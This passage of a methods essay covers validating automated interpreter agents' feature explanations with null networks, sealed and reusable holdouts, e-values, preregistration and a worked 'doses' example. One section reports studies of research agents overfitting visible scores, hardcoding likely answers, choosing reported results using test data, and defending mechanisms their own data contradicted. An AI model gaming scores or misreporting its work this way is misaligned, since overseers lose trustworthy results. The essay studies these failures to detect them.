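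For an interpreter agent, the identical analysis includes the agent's instructions and tools, the number of explanations it tries, the rule for choosing among them and the scorer. Leaving out a step can make the null score too low. Suppose the agent tries five explanations of a unit with no pattern, each with a true balanced accuracy of 0.5. On a test with 12 inputs of each kind, a single explanation would average 0.50, but the best of five with independent errors would average about 0.62. If the agent chose the best of five on the trained network, its score there should be compared with 0.62.

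Researchers can also build artificial units whose firing depends on the design of the test. For example, a unit could fire only on the middle token of each passage, or only on long passages, and the agent would then try to explain it. If an explanation about the passages' subject matter gets a high score, something in the pipeline is exposing the answers. A unit that fires on the names of animals could serve as the positive control.

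### Choosing a null that fits the claim

There is a good objection to using random networks as nulls. A random network isn't empty, because its inputs have structure and the network may preserve it. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz plus some noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

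which is still a mixture of the same few features, only in different directions. Their experiments with small random networks suggest that such networks may even make the features easier to separate. A sparse autoencoder that finds a "papers" feature in an untrained network has then found something real, and it would be unfair to call the result a false positive.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that different nulls suit different questions, so researchers should choose one that fits their claim and say which one they used. For example, in an experiment on place names, a probe could predict the locations of places fairly well (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect) from the embeddings of Pythia-160M, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers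 raised it slightly. Comparing the probe only with guessing would have made the trained layers seem responsible for information that was mostly in the embeddings already, whereas comparing them with random layers shows how much they added.

The table matches some common claims to nulls that would test them.

| Claim | Suitable null |
|---|---|
| The explanation predicts this unit's activations | Explanations of other units |
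| Training created the feature | The same network with all its weights random |
| The layers compute the feature, and it isn't simply present in the embeddings | Trained embeddings with random layers |
| The autoencoder learned the feature from the model's activations | An autoencoder with a frozen random encoder or decoder |
| The agent found the answer in its experiments | Permuted experimental results |

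An agent that passes one of these tests may fail another. For example, "fires on the word 'papers'" could be an accurate explanation, and so pass the test in the first row, even if the feature existed before training. Comparing against these nulls also wouldn't reveal that an explanation is too narrow. If the unit responded to animals, the explanation "dogs" would still outperform all of them.

Unlike a probe, an interpreter agent may notice that it is working on a null network. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so an agent that can read its output might rightly report that there is nothing to explain. That report wouldn't show how the agent would treat a meaningless unit in a working model. A random direction in the activations of a normal network would be harder for the agent to notice, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in most of the random directions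 they looked at.

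## Keeping confirmation data independent while the agent keeps experimenting

Constructed units and null networks show how far to trust an agent in general. Grading its explanation of a particular unit still requires confirmation data, which are hard to keep independent while the agent keeps experimenting. If the agent sees its score, revises the explanation and asks for another score, the test set has become selection data, even if the agent never read any of its items.

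### How a held-out set wears out

Take a test set of 100 items, half of which activate the unit, and an explanation so poor that the scorer's predictions from it are no better than coin tosses. It gets 50 right. The agent rewords the explanation, which changes the prediction for one item at random, and keeps the new wording only if the score goes up. If w predictions are wrong, the chance of fixing one is w/100, so after t attempts the expected number of wrong predictions is

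50 × 0.99ᵗ

The expected score rises to 0.59 after 20 attempts, 0.70 after 50 and 0.82 after 100. On new items the explanation would still score 0.50. Testing 100 unrelated worthless explanations and keeping the best would give only about 0.63. Revision inflates the score more because the agent learns from each result whether one prediction is now right, and builds the next version of the explanation on that.

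A larger held-out set can be reused more times before its scores become misleading, but enough reuse will still make them misleading. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 variables, all random numbers unrelated to the label. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

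A real explanation has less freedom than the one in the first example, because a short phrase like "dogs" can't adjust its prediction separately for each of 100 items. A longer phrase like "dogs, except in recipes, plus the word 'Tuesday'" has begun to fit individual answers. Explanations that gain exceptions from round to round therefore deserve more suspicion than short ones.

### What research agents do with data they can reuse

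Agents that do machine-learning research can overfit in the same way, and researchers have studied them more closely. The results depend heavily on what the agent can see and what its instructions reward.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran Claude-based agents on eight tasks, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw a validation score after every round, and their scores on a hidden holdout set tracked it. The researchers then compressed each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a fresh agent without the validation data. The fresh agent roughly matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. This supports the idea that a strategy of only a few words can contain little information specific to the data used to score it.

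When agents were given the validation examples and told to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The study's reassuring results also came from validation sets of at least 5,000 items, whereas an interpreter agent may see scores based on ten or twenty.

Some agents overfit without such an extreme instruction. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents tried to lower a visible error score on Quran recitation data. Three runs with GPT-5.5 averaged 0.007, compared with 0.078 for three runs with Claude Opus 4.8. But the GPT-5.5 programs contained 19 to 41 fixed numbers that could be stored answers, while the Claude programs contained none.

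In a statistics paper, *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured at two dates. The researchers asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result (p ≤ 0.05) in 54% of datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's analysis programs on new datasets, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about what chance would produce. The programs were sound, and the error came from using the same data to choose them and to run them.

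These figures don't measure dishonesty. The prompt asked for something compelling but also encouraged agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had used the data to decide which tests to count.

Sometimes the software around the model selects which results to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They took five candidate results from each project and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. Both systems still favoured candidates with high test scores, which means they had used the test data to choose what to report, even though they had not trained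 on it.

Luo and colleagues also had a language model look for such faults. It was right 51% of the time when it read only the final paper, and 74% when it also read the logs and code. An interpreter agent's final explanation is much shorter than a paper and reveals even less about how many versions came before it.

Agents don't always report selectively. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the code and model calls behind two agent-written papers and found no significant misreporting. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two papers are too few to show how often agents misreport, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) collects contrary cases, including agents that defended mechanisms their own data contradicted. The instructions agents receive probably have a large effect on how they report.

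### A sealed set, opened once

The simplest remedy is to hide a test set until the agent has finished. Before the run, software draws the items without using any explanation and stores them where the agent can't reach them. The agent can run any number of experiments on other data before submitting one final explanation. The scorer then grades that explanation on the hidden items, and the researchers report the result whatever it is. This is Kriegeskorte's split between selection and confirmation data, with the access restriction added.

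Ordinary statistics apply to the result because nothing in the sealed set influenced the explanation. With 100 items of each kind and a true balanced accuracy of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.03.

The agent must have no way to read the confirmation data while it experiments. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that code written by a language model might use validation data by accident, and that no statistical correction can repair the p-values afterwards. Bertran and colleagues kept their validation examples out of the agent's workspace and let it request scores only through a separate program. An agent with internet access can also look up a sparse-autoencoder feature's top passages on Neuronpedia, so the confirmation data shouldn't include those passages.

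The drawback is that the agent needs a new sealed set each time it learns that an explanation failed and tries again. Similarly, if developers read the sealed scores for 50 features and rewrite the agent's instructions in response, those features no longer provide an independent test of the new version.

### New items for every round

Brain scans are expensive, but running a language model on another thousand sentences costs very little. An agent could therefore test every revision on new items and get an unbiased score in each round.

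Even if an agent tests each round on new items, it can't report the score from its best round as confirmation, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. The chosen explanation has to be tested on one more set of new items.

New items are also only as independent as the process that produces them. Random passages from a large body of text are a good source, although a unit that activates on one passage in a thousand requires about 100,000 passages to find 100 activating ones. A language model can write activating sentences more cheaply, but it tends to write similar ones each time. If the scorer's successes and failures on n sentences have an average correlation of ρ, the sentences carry about as much information as

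n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 sentences and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 17. A new batch from the same prompt can also repeat the writer's old blind spots. Changing the writer or the source of text between development and the final test gives some protection.

### The reusable holdout

If new data are scarce, researchers can reuse a test set but limit what each answer reveals. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this. It uses a training set, which the analyst can see, and a holdout set, which the analyst can't. It also needs a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. For an interpreter agent, a query would be "How often are the predictions from this explanation right?" Each query then goes through these steps:

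1. Calculate the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set.
2. Add random noise to the threshold, and check whether the difference between the two averages exceeds it.
3. If it doesn't, return the training average. The agent learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If it does, return the holdout average with a little noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
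5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single holdout item, so the agent can't learn enough about individual items to fit them.

With suitable settings, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen distance τ of the truth, with probability at least 1 − β. The guarantee requires that the holdout items be drawn independently from the population of interest, that each query average values between 0 and 1, and that the agent learn nothing about the holdout set by another route. The proof uses T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ / (96 ln(4m/β)), where m is the number of queries. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of m, so the agent can make a great many queries if few of them expose overfitting.

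In the simulation with random variables, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. In a second simulation, where 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. But Dwork and colleagues used looser settings there than the proof requires, and said they had not intended the proof's values for direct use.

A simpler mechanism, the ladder, tells the agent only whether its latest attempt beat the previous best. Bertran and colleagues set limits of 50 attempts and 7 improvements. An agent that sees only yes or no can arrive at its seventh improvement by at most about 14 million different sequences of answers. That sounds like a lot, but it is few enough to allow for all of them. With n test items, the error at the j-th improvement is at most

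√( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n )

where N_j is the number of possible sequences and δ_j is the allowed chance of failure at that step. With 5,000 items, this is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. Agents with this feedback did at least as well on the hidden holdout sets as agents that saw full scores, on all eight tasks.

Yes-or-no feedback isn't safe by itself, since the agent in the coin-toss example used only that. The protection comes from the limit on improvements and the size of the test set. With 100 items, the same formula allows an error of 33 points at the seventh improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test the result on one benchmark. It divides an error budget among all possible histories of accepted and rejected changes.

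The table compares how many items each method needs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that scores are within 0.1 of the truth. The figures are new calculations from the published bounds and a standard inequality for averages. All figures but the first allow for 100 attempts.

| Method | Feedback to the agent | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed set | None until the final score | 185 |
| Ladder | Yes or no, with at most 10 improvements | About 1,700 |
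| New items for every attempt | 100 scores | About 41,500 |
| Thresholdout | 100 scores, with a budget of 10 | About 14 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors would be much smaller, especially for Thresholdout. Still, an interpreter agent that can easily get new text has little reason to use a reusable holdout. It can develop explanations on reused data, where an inflated score does limited harm, and keep a few hundred sealed items for the final test. Reusable holdouts make more sense for collections that are hard to extend, such as a set of human-labelled images.

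### Tests that can stop at any time

A sealed set has a fixed size, which wastes items if the answer is clear after 30. Checking an ordinary p-value after every item and stopping once it falls below 0.05 would produce far more than 5% false positives. E-values allow checking after every item without inflating the false positive rate.

An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet doesn't make money on average, so a large payout is evidence against it. The chance that an e-value reaches 1/α when the null hypothesis is true is at most α. If each new item contributes a non-negative factor whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever happened before, then the chance that the running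 product *ever* reaches 1/α is also at most α. The researcher can therefore check the result after every item and stop at any time.

Suppose an explanation has to beat a balanced accuracy of 0.70. The null hypothesis is that its true accuracy is 0.70 or less. For each test, software tosses a coin to decide whether to draw an activating or a non-activating item, and the scorer makes its prediction. A correct prediction multiplies the total by 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21. A wrong one multiplies it by 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. If the true accuracy is exactly 0.70, the expected factor is

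0.70 × (0.85/0.70) + 0.30 × (0.15/0.30) = 1

The explanation passes when the total reaches 20, a threshold that limits false positives to 5%. Sixteen correct predictions in a row would be enough, as would 19 correct and one wrong. An explanation with a true accuracy of 0.90 would typically need about 30 items.

If the agent revises the explanation partway through and uses three versions on the way to 20, the result shows that at least one of them beat 0.70, but not necessarily the last. To test the last version, the agent has to start again from 1 with new items. Each restart adds another chance of a false positive, so an agent that plans to test up to ten versions should require a total of 200 instead of 20.

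POPPER, an agent system from Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, uses e-values to test scientific hypotheses. One agent proposes an experiment that could count against the null hypothesis. It sees descriptions of the available datasets and the results of earlier tests, but not the raw data. A language model checks whether the experiment is relevant, and a second agent runs it and calculates a p-value. The system turns this into an e-value with

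e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = ½, this becomes 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 1 gives 0.5 and a p-value of 0.0001 gives 50.

In one run, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first experiment, on physical interactions between proteins, gave p = 1.0 and a total of 0.5. The second, on gene activity across tissues, gave p = 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave p = 0.00047. The reported total was 30.78, which fits the formula if the failed third experiment counted as 0.5. POPPER needed a total of 10, because Huang and colleagues had set the error rate at 10%.

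To measure the real error rate, they shuffled the columns of the datasets so that the null hypotheses were true. The table shows the share of these cases in which each system wrongly reported a finding.

| System | DiscoveryBench (six fields) | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.173 |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 0.134 | 0.340 | 0.300 |

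POPPER detected between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Its error rates are close to or below the target of 0.10, but the third row shows that the mathematics alone can't guarantee this. The theory assumes that each experiment tests something the main null hypothesis implies, and that the agent calculates its p-values correctly. These results are for Claude Sonnet 3.5. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, the error rate was 0.23 on DiscoveryBench and 0.78 on the interleukin-2 hypotheses.

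A poorly chosen null hypothesis can let an interpreter agent keep a wrong explanation. If a unit responds to all animals and the null is "this unit has nothing to do with dogs", the agent would correctly reject the null and still keep the overly narrow explanation "dogs". The null in the worked example is better because it concerns accuracy on items chosen without using the explanation.

POPPER tests one hypothesis at a time, but an agent may have thousands of features to explain. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a system keeps proposing new hypotheses about a model's behaviour. It builds on the e-BH procedure, which keeps the expected share of false findings among those accepted at or below a chosen level α. With N hypotheses, e-BH finds the largest k for which the k highest e-values are all at least N/(αk), and accepts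 those k hypotheses. If an agent tests 1,000 explanations with α = 0.1 and accepts 500, each of the 500 needs an e-value of at least 20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops e-value tests for audits in which earlier failures guide the choice of the next case.

### Deciding the test in advance

None of these methods helps if the agent or its developers can change the test after seeing the result. Preregistration prevents this. Before anyone opens the confirmation data, the software should save a dated record of at least four choices:

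- The exact wording of the explanation, so that nobody can add an exception after seeing which items failed.
- The source of the inputs and the number of items, so that nobody can switch to a body of text on which the explanation happens to do well.
- The scorer, including its model, its prompt and the activation level that counts as a response.
- The pass mark, and what happens if the scorer returns no answer.

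The agent can keep exploring until it files this record, which software can do in a fraction of a second. The difficulty comes afterwards, when a promising explanation narrowly fails and nobody may switch to a different scorer to make it pass.

Gunsilius and colleagues provide some evidence that planning a test in advance helps detect real effects. They set their imaginary programme to raise employment by 6.2 percentage points. A test fixed in advance detected this effect in 79% of datasets, while the agents' own analyses, rerun on new data, found an effect 68% of the time on average. Both rates are valid, unlike the 100% that the agents reported from the original data, which they had also used to choose their analyses.

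They also offer a correction for cases where no new data exist. It uses the fact that software, unlike a person, can forget what it saw and start again. The researchers rerun the agent on many random subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If u is the original p-value, the corrected one is

p = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

where a₁ is how often the agent chooses the analysis again on subsamples where its p-value is u or lower, and a₀ is how often it does so on the rest. In the simulations without a real effect, GPT-6-Luna made the same choice about 10% of the time on favourable subsamples and 0.3% on the others. At those rates, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.51.

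With 640 reruns per analysis, the correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%. With 240 reruns, it detected the real effect in only 49.5% of datasets, so new data are better when they are available. An interpreter agent would also rarely write exactly the same explanation twice, so researchers would need a rule for deciding when two wordings count as the same.

### Neuroscience that designs its own stimuli

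Some neuroscientists now work much like an interpreter agent. They build a model of what a neuron responds to, use it to design a new stimulus, and show that stimulus to the same neuron. Walker and colleagues introduced one version of this design, called an inception loop, in 2019. In the later paper *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers showed mice 5,100 natural images while recording thousands of neurons. They trained a neural network to predict the responses, used it to create new images, and presented those images to the same neurons.

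In *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018) aimed to use artificial images to push a single recording site in V4, a visual area of the primate brain, beyond its highest natural firing rate. Their full paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), reports that the images did this predictably. The method also gave them partly independent control over whole populations of sites, though they describe this control as not yet perfect.

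A new recording is a strong test of the model because noise in the first session can't make a neuron fire in the second, and the model could easily be wrong about an image unlike any in its training set. But a high firing rate shows only that the image excites the neuron. Many different images might excite it equally well, and the experiment produces an image rather than an explanation in words.

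In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested verbal explanations of what individual voxels respond to. They scanned three people listening to 20 hours of stories, then trained models to predict each voxel's response from a language model's representation of the text. For a given voxel, they found the short phrases with the highest predicted responses and had a language model summarise them, for example as "food preparation". They then prompted a language model to turn the summaries into new stories, with each paragraph focused on one voxel's explanation. The same three people read these stories in later scanning sessions.

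The researchers tested 17 voxels per person, which they chose because the models predicted them well and because they seemed to respond to different things. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraphs than to the others. The average increase across all 51 was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. The effect was statistically significant in each person.

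For the ten voxels that didn't respond more, the stories generally matched their explanations, and the predictive models responded to the stories as expected. Antonello and colleagues concluded that most failures came from the models, which had looked accurate on held-out scans. They would have missed this if they had checked the explanations only against the models. An explanation was more likely to succeed if two models, built from different language models, agreed about what the voxel responded to. An interpreter agent could run a similar check with little effort by having two different explainers work on the same unit and treating disagreement as a warning sign.

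They also used the method to tell similar regions apart. Three brain areas that respond to places each reacted to the paragraphs written for the other two. The researchers then looked for explanations that should activate one area and leave the other two quiet, and tested them in another scan. This worked for two areas, with "location names" for one and, surprisingly, "unappetizing foods" for the other. The third explanation, "spatial positioning and directions", still activated all three. This test was harder than the first because it concentrated on stimuli for which the predictions of rival explanations differed.

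The new scans remove only some kinds of dependence. Their noise is independent of the noise in the original 20 hours, so chance readings in the original data can't affect the new results. The stories are also new, and the switch from listening to reading shows that the results don't depend on sound. But the explanations still determined what the stories were about. One explanation was "birthdays", and Antonello and colleagues think the voxel more plausibly responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. Birthday paragraphs would activate it in either case. The researchers therefore present their explanations as partial, and say that a success doesn't rule out other triggers.

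An interpreter agent gets less from this design than a neuroscientist does, because a network's activations have no noise for a second session to remove. To get a comparable benefit, the agent's final test would have to include paragraphs about weddings, funerals and office parties, written by someone who had not seen the agent's hypothesis, "birthdays".

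## A validation procedure, worked through on one feature

Each remedy prevents a different error, so anyone running or auditing an interpreter agent needs to apply several, in a sensible order. The table gives one such order. This combination is new, and no journal, laboratory or regulator has adopted it as a standard.

| Step | Error it catches | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the texts it covers | A claim that shifts to fit the results | After the test, "doses" becomes "doses in leaflets" |
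| 2. Log every input, score and discarded explanation | Hidden selection | The paper shows one explanation and the log shows forty |
| 3. Freeze the explanation | Tuning to the test | The wording changes after someone has seen a test score |
| 4. Have a separate process draw the confirmation data without seeing the explanation | Tests written from the explanation | Every activating test passage fits the explanation suspiciously well |
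| 5. Score the explanation beside a baseline label, a shuffled explanation, the best explanation-free rule and a null network | Credit for something other than the explanation | One of the comparisons scores about as well |
| 6. Report missed and false activations separately | Explanations that are too narrow or too broad | A good average hides a high error rate of one kind |
| 7. Publish the number of candidates | The winner's curse | A result picked from hundreds looks like the only one |

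Suppose an agent has studied a sparse-autoencoder feature in a language model and concluded that it responds to doses of medicine, as in "take 200 mg twice a day". The feature and its results are invented, but the calculations apply to real features.

### Before the test

The explanation "doses of medicine" is too vague to test, so the researchers turn it into the claim that a scorer who reads it can tell which 64-token passages of English web text activate the feature, with a balanced accuracy above 0.80. They count a passage as activating if the feature exceeds 1% of its highest recorded value. For the explanation to pass, they require the whole 95% confidence interval for balanced accuracy to lie above 0.80.

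This claim covers only what activates the feature. To say that the feature makes the model write about doses, they would have to turn it up or down and observe the output.

The software around the agent keeps the log, so the agent can't leave anything out. Here the log contains 60 probe inputs and nine explanations, including "numbers" and "hospital notes". When the agent settles on "doses of medicine", the software saves a dated copy of the wording.

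Some current evaluations combine writing an explanation with grading it. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads a feature's most strongly activating passages and returns a description and a score in the same answer. The paper also validates GPT-4o's judgements against people's. This validation helps show that GPT-4o reads the passages sensibly, but it doesn't show that the description would predict the feature's response to new passages.

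### How many passages to test

A separate program now runs the subject model on new web text and draws the test passages. Let s be the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts (sensitivity) and c the share of other passages that it rejects (specificity). With n₁ activating and n₀ other passages, the 95% margin of error for balanced accuracy is about

1.96 × ½ × √( s(1 − s)/n₁ + c(1 − c)/n₀ )

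If s and c are both 0.80, 12 passages of each kind give a margin of 0.16, so a measured score of 0.80 could come from an explanation whose true score is 0.65 or 0.95. The researchers choose 200 of each kind because that reduces the margin to 0.04.

Many published scores come from far fewer examples. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, scores each feature on 14 sequences: two with the highest activations, two drawn in proportion to activation, and ten random ones. By the same formula, the margin for one feature is about 0.23. This matters less when comparing whole autoencoders, the benchmark's main purpose, because averaging over many features cancels much of the noise, but it matters a great deal to someone who looks up a single feature's score. Chen had this problem when comparing rival explanations on ten windows per feature. The best explanation differed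 between two halves of the same test set about as often as it differed between two different test sets.

The mix of passages also affects the score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the *SAEBench* score as plain accuracy over the 14 windows. A scorer that answered "no" every time would get the ten random ones right and score 0.71. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports following the *SAEBench* defaults, but it lists two top passages, ten drawn in proportion to activation and only two random ones. On that mix, answering "yes" every time would score 0.86. The list may contain an error, but a reader can't interpret either paper's scores without knowing the mix. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because a constant answer always scores 0.5.

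### Sampling by activation level

Explanations often miss weak activations, which people also find harder to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people tried to spot the one passage that didn't activate a feature among several that did. They were right 78% of the time for the strongest activations and less often for weaker ones. The test therefore needs passages from every activation level. A purely random sample of activating passages would contain few strong ones, because most activations are weak.

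The solution is to sample each level separately and weight the results by how common each level is. The program runs two million passages through the model and finds 2,000 that activate the feature. It divides them into three levels and draws 200.

| Activation | Passages found | Share | Tested | Accepted by the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 5% | 60 | 60 (100%) |
| Medium | 300 | 15% | 60 | 57 (95%) |
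| Weak | 1,600 | 80% | 80 | 71 (89%) |

The scorer accepted 188 of the 200, or 94%. But each weak passage in the test stands for 20 in the text, while each strong one stands for fewer than two. The weighted sensitivity is

0.05 × 1.00 + 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.8875 = 0.90

The explanation therefore misses about 10% of activating passages, not 6%. If the levels were deciles, each would contain the same number of passages, and equal samples from each would need no weighting.

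Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, take this idea further for images. They give each image its own chance of selection, q, and weight each selected image by p/q, where p is its chance in a uniform draw. An image gets a high q if it activates the neuron strongly and an image model that is inexpensive to run rates it as a likely match for the explanation. This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth as many human labels.

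The model that helps choose the images has to read the explanation, which step 4 forbids. The weights correct for this as long as every image has some chance of selection, but choosing images by activation alone is a simpler safeguard. Oikarinen and colleagues found this less efficient than their full method but much better than uniform sampling.

### Scoring it beside the comparisons

The program also draws 200 passages at random from those that don't activate the feature, and the scorer wrongly accepts ten of them. Specificity is 0.95, so balanced accuracy is 0.93, with a margin of about 0.03. The explanation passes, and the researchers then run the comparisons.

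| What they scored | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The agent's explanation, "doses of medicine" | 0.93 |
| One-shot label, "medical text" | 0.82 |
| Best explanation-free rule, "accept if the passage contains a digit" | 0.78 |
| A shuffled explanation from another feature | 0.50 |
| The agent's explanations of features in 20 random-weight networks | 0.93 or more in 4 of 20 |

The first three comparisons support the explanation. The scorer did well only with the right explanation, and the agent's wording scored higher than both the low-effort label and the digit rule on the same passages. The researchers had picked the digit rule from a list of 20 using development data, so its score isn't inflated.

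Four of the 20 null networks did at least as well as the trained network, so p = (1 + 4)/21, or about 0.24. The explanation still predicts the feature's activations, but the researchers have no good evidence that training created the feature, so they shouldn't write that the model "has learned the concept of a dose".

A simple baseline label can be hard to beat. Oikarinen and colleagues had crowd workers grade explanations of 100 neurons in each of two vision networks, across the whole range of activations. MAIA's explanations had average correlations of 0.12 and 0.09. Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron from a fixed list, got 0.18 and 0.15. Oikarinen and colleagues think MAIA and similar methods concentrate on the strongest activations and produce overly specific descriptions.

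But the study used the same ImageNet images to generate most of the explanations and to grade them. This probably helped Linear Explanations most, because it fits its labels to the full range of activations. The advantage may be small, since the labels come from a fixed list and the study used tens of thousands of images. Grading the explanations on new images would show how large it is.

### Missed and false activations

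The researchers now read the scorer's mistakes. Of the 12 activating passages the scorer rejected, nine are recipes with lines such as "add 5 ml of vanilla". Of the ten inactive passages it accepted, two state a dose in words, such as "two tablets after meals". The other eight mention no dose, so the scorer misread them.

This pattern suggests that the feature responds to the abbreviations "mg" and "ml". That would also explain the null networks' results, since random networks can have such features too. If the researchers change the explanation to "mg and ml", they can't keep the score of 0.93, because they need to test the new explanation on new confirmation data.

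The false activations matter more than 5% suggests, because the feature is active on only one passage in a thousand. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, 100 activate it and 99,900 don't. The scorer accepts 90 of the first group and 4,995 of the second, so the precision is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 0.018

Only 1.8% of the passages that the explanation picks out activate the feature, and this precision estimate is rough. Ten errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 9%, which puts precision between 1% and 3%. For precision to reach 50%, the scorer could wrongly accept only about one inactive passage in 1,100. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing more than 3,300 inactive passages, even if the scorer made no mistakes.

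Many features are rarer still. Paulo and colleagues put activating contexts at less than 0.01% of the relevant total for each feature.

Part of the 1.8% comes from the scorer, because eight of the ten errors were misreadings. If the two real errors are typical, about 1% of inactive passages state a dose, and precision would be about 8%. Two cases are too few to rely on, so the researchers should report both figures and the number of errors behind each. Human graders have the same difficulty. Oikarinen and colleagues measured a 13% error rate among their crowd workers, and point out that even a small error rate produces more false positives than true positives when a concept is rare.

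Balanced accuracy hides this problem. For example, a feature might be active on one text in a thousand. If a perfect explanation of that feature is broadened until it also matches an equal number of texts on which the feature is inactive, balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) falls from 1 to 0.67.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tried this on 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. In one test they randomly removed half of the correct labels to simulate an explanation that is too narrow. In the other they added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, to simulate an explanation that is too broad. Balanced accuracy failed the second test. Correlation passed both, but failed the second when they calculated it on a top-and-random set. The other measures that passed both were cosine similarity, F1, intersection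 over union and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Balanced accuracy is still useful for comparing explanations on one test set, but a report should also give precision at natural frequency. For the dose feature, the F1 score at natural frequency is only 0.03.

### Publishing the search

The published result should report how many features the team examined, how many explanations the agent tried for each, and how many times anyone opened a confirmation set. The nine explanations of the dose feature don't bias the test, because the agent chose among them beforehand.

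Choosing which feature to report after seeing the test results does cause harm. Suppose the team put 300 features through the full procedure and wrote up the dose feature because it had the neatest result. If all 300 explanations had a true balanced accuracy of exactly 0.80, seven or eight would still pass by luck. Readers can allow for this if they know about the other 299.

### Standards for different uses

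People use exploratory labels, like most of those on Neuronpedia, to decide where to look next, and a wrong label wastes some of their time. An exploratory label needs only a record of how the agent produced it and a clear note that nobody has tested it. A quick score on reused data is fine for ranking these labels, as long as nobody reports the score as a measure of accuracy.

A published claim about a particular feature should go through all seven steps. If the claim is about a method, such as "our agent explains features better than the one-shot method", the researchers should apply the steps to a random sample of features and report the results for every one, including those the agent gave up on.

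A safety decision needs stronger evidence. Someone independent of the agent's developers should draw and hold the confirmation data, and the texts should resemble what the deployed model will process, including attempts to evade detection. The test also has to measure what matters for the intended use. If a company wants to use the dose feature as an alarm for medical advice, it needs to know what share of texts with doses activate the feature. That share is the precision figure, about 8%, so the alarm would miss more than nine in ten of these texts even though the explanation scored 0.93.

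Barez and colleagues similarly want regulators to treat automated explanations as weak evidence until those explanations pass human or causal checks, and to re-evaluate earlier analyses whenever developers fine-tune the model or improve the pipeline.

### How other proposals compare

Barez and colleagues also propose a general protocol for interpretability methods. Researchers define the scope, choose baselines such as random directions, run the method with different random seeds and settings, and measure five things: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. They then report all five, including unfavourable results. This protocol is broader than the seven steps, especially on causal tests and stability. But it doesn't require researchers to count discarded explanations, so a team could follow it and still report only the best of forty explanations.

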